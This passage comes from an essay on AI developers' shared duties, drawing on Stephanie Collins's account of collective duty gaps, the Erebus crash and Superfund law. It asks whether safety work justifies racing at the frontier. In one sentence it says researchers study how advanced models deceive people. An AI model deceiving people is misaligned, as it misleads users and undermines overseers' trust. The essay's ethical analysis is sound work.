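These contributions might be generosity rather than duty. In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins asks who must repair a harm that a group has caused when no member did enough wrong to owe the repair. In 1979 an Air New Zealand jet crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. An inquiry blamed the airline's administrative procedures more than the individuals who had made the mistake. Collins calls it a collective duty gap when, as in this case, someone ought to help the victims' families but it is unclear why any particular employee should have to.

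She argues that a group can have a duty that is shared among its members only if the group can make decisions. An airline qualifies because it has procedures for deciding and acting, but "polluters" do not, and the same seems true of "AI developers". On this view, A cannot owe B's share of the industry's duty, because the industry has no such duty. A may still have a demanding duty of its own, which depends on how much good A could do and how much it can be morally required to do. Dividing 90 units by three would not help to settle that. If A, B and C set up a joint body with the power to decide and assign tasks, they could then have a duty to share.

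Collins thinks that by exchanging commitments, people can also take on duties to cover for one another. In her example, Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts. Bert takes reasonable care but drops his piano on Anne's foot, and he cannot pay her hospital bill. Charles ought to help because people who exchange commitments to an aim owe each other support in pursuing it, much as if they had insured each other.

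Collins's account explains why cooperating developers should insure one another against bad luck, but not against recklessness. Suppose A, B and C have committed to one another to develop AI for medicine. If B's system hurts someone despite reasonable precautions and B cannot pay, A owes the victim some help. If B had skipped its safety case, Collins's account would give A no duty to help the victim or otherwise make up for B's defection.

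A careful developer might owe more than a bystander because it is better able to help. Collins doubts that ability can settle who must repair a past harm. If Qantas, the Australian airline, had been much richer than Air New Zealand and had gained passengers from Air New Zealand's crash, it still would not have owed the victims' families money. But ability matters more for safety research, because the research is meant to prevent harm. A strong swimmer has more reason to rescue a drowning child than someone who can barely swim, although neither put the child in the water.

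Even so, ability is a better guide to who should do the work than to who should pay for it. Varian finds that when only the total amount of work matters, it is most efficient for the party with the lowest costs to do all of it, but the party with the most to gain relative to its costs may do it instead. If C could do a unit of research for $5 million and A could do it for $10 million, it would be best for C to do the work and A to help pay for it. C's refusal is unfair and also makes the research more expensive.

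Profit from the race is a weaker ground for this obligation. A does not usually profit from B's carelessness, and may lose customers because of it. But A's income comes from the same activity that makes the safety work necessary, so A cannot treat this work as charity unrelated to its business.

The clearest difference between A and a bystander is that A has added to the danger. Anthropic reports that language models could find under 20% of the software flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Attackers can use this ability too, so a developer that helped create it has a stronger duty to repair vulnerable software than a university that did not.

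The law sometimes makes one contributor to a harm pay the shares of others. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, if several companies polluted a waste site and there is no reasonable way to divide the harm, a court can make one of them pay for the entire cleanup. That company may have to cover the shares of bankrupt polluters, though it can seek money from the solvent ones. A rich neighbour that played no part in the pollution owes nothing. By analogy, a careful developer could owe more than its share for dangers that it and a rival created together, but not for a danger that came from the rival alone.

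### A reason to stay at the frontier?

If greater ability strengthens A's duty to do safety work, A may conclude that it also has a duty to maintain that ability. It could argue that only a company with leading models and large profits can do the most valuable safety work, so it must keep racing. A would then be using its duty to reduce the danger to justify racing, which adds to the danger.

But a duty to help when one can does not imply a duty to stay as capable as possible. A strong swimmer ought to save a drowning child, but she need not spend her life training in case one falls in, and she certainly may not train in a way that puts children at risk of drowning.

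A also has to count the harm that racing does. If its presence at the front makes B and C more reckless, the harm could outweigh the benefit of any extra research it can do there.

Some safety work requires advanced models. Researchers need access to the newest systems to study how they deceive people, and defenders need to find software flaws before attackers do. But to find flaws first, A needs a lead over attackers, not over other developers. Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and VulnCheck says AI is useful for this work well beyond any single frontier model. If they are right, a company some way behind the leader could do much of the same work. Providing grants and testing tools depends even less on being first.

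Researchers can also get access to a frontier model without building one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion experiment. The project would have substantial computing power and would study leading developers' models under agreements with them. A could fulfil part of its duty by giving such a project money, staff and access to its models. Someone would still have to build the models, so the project would not end the race, but A could no longer say that safety research required it to compete. A developer that gives safety research as its reason for racing should be willing to hand that research over to an outside body that could do it equally well.
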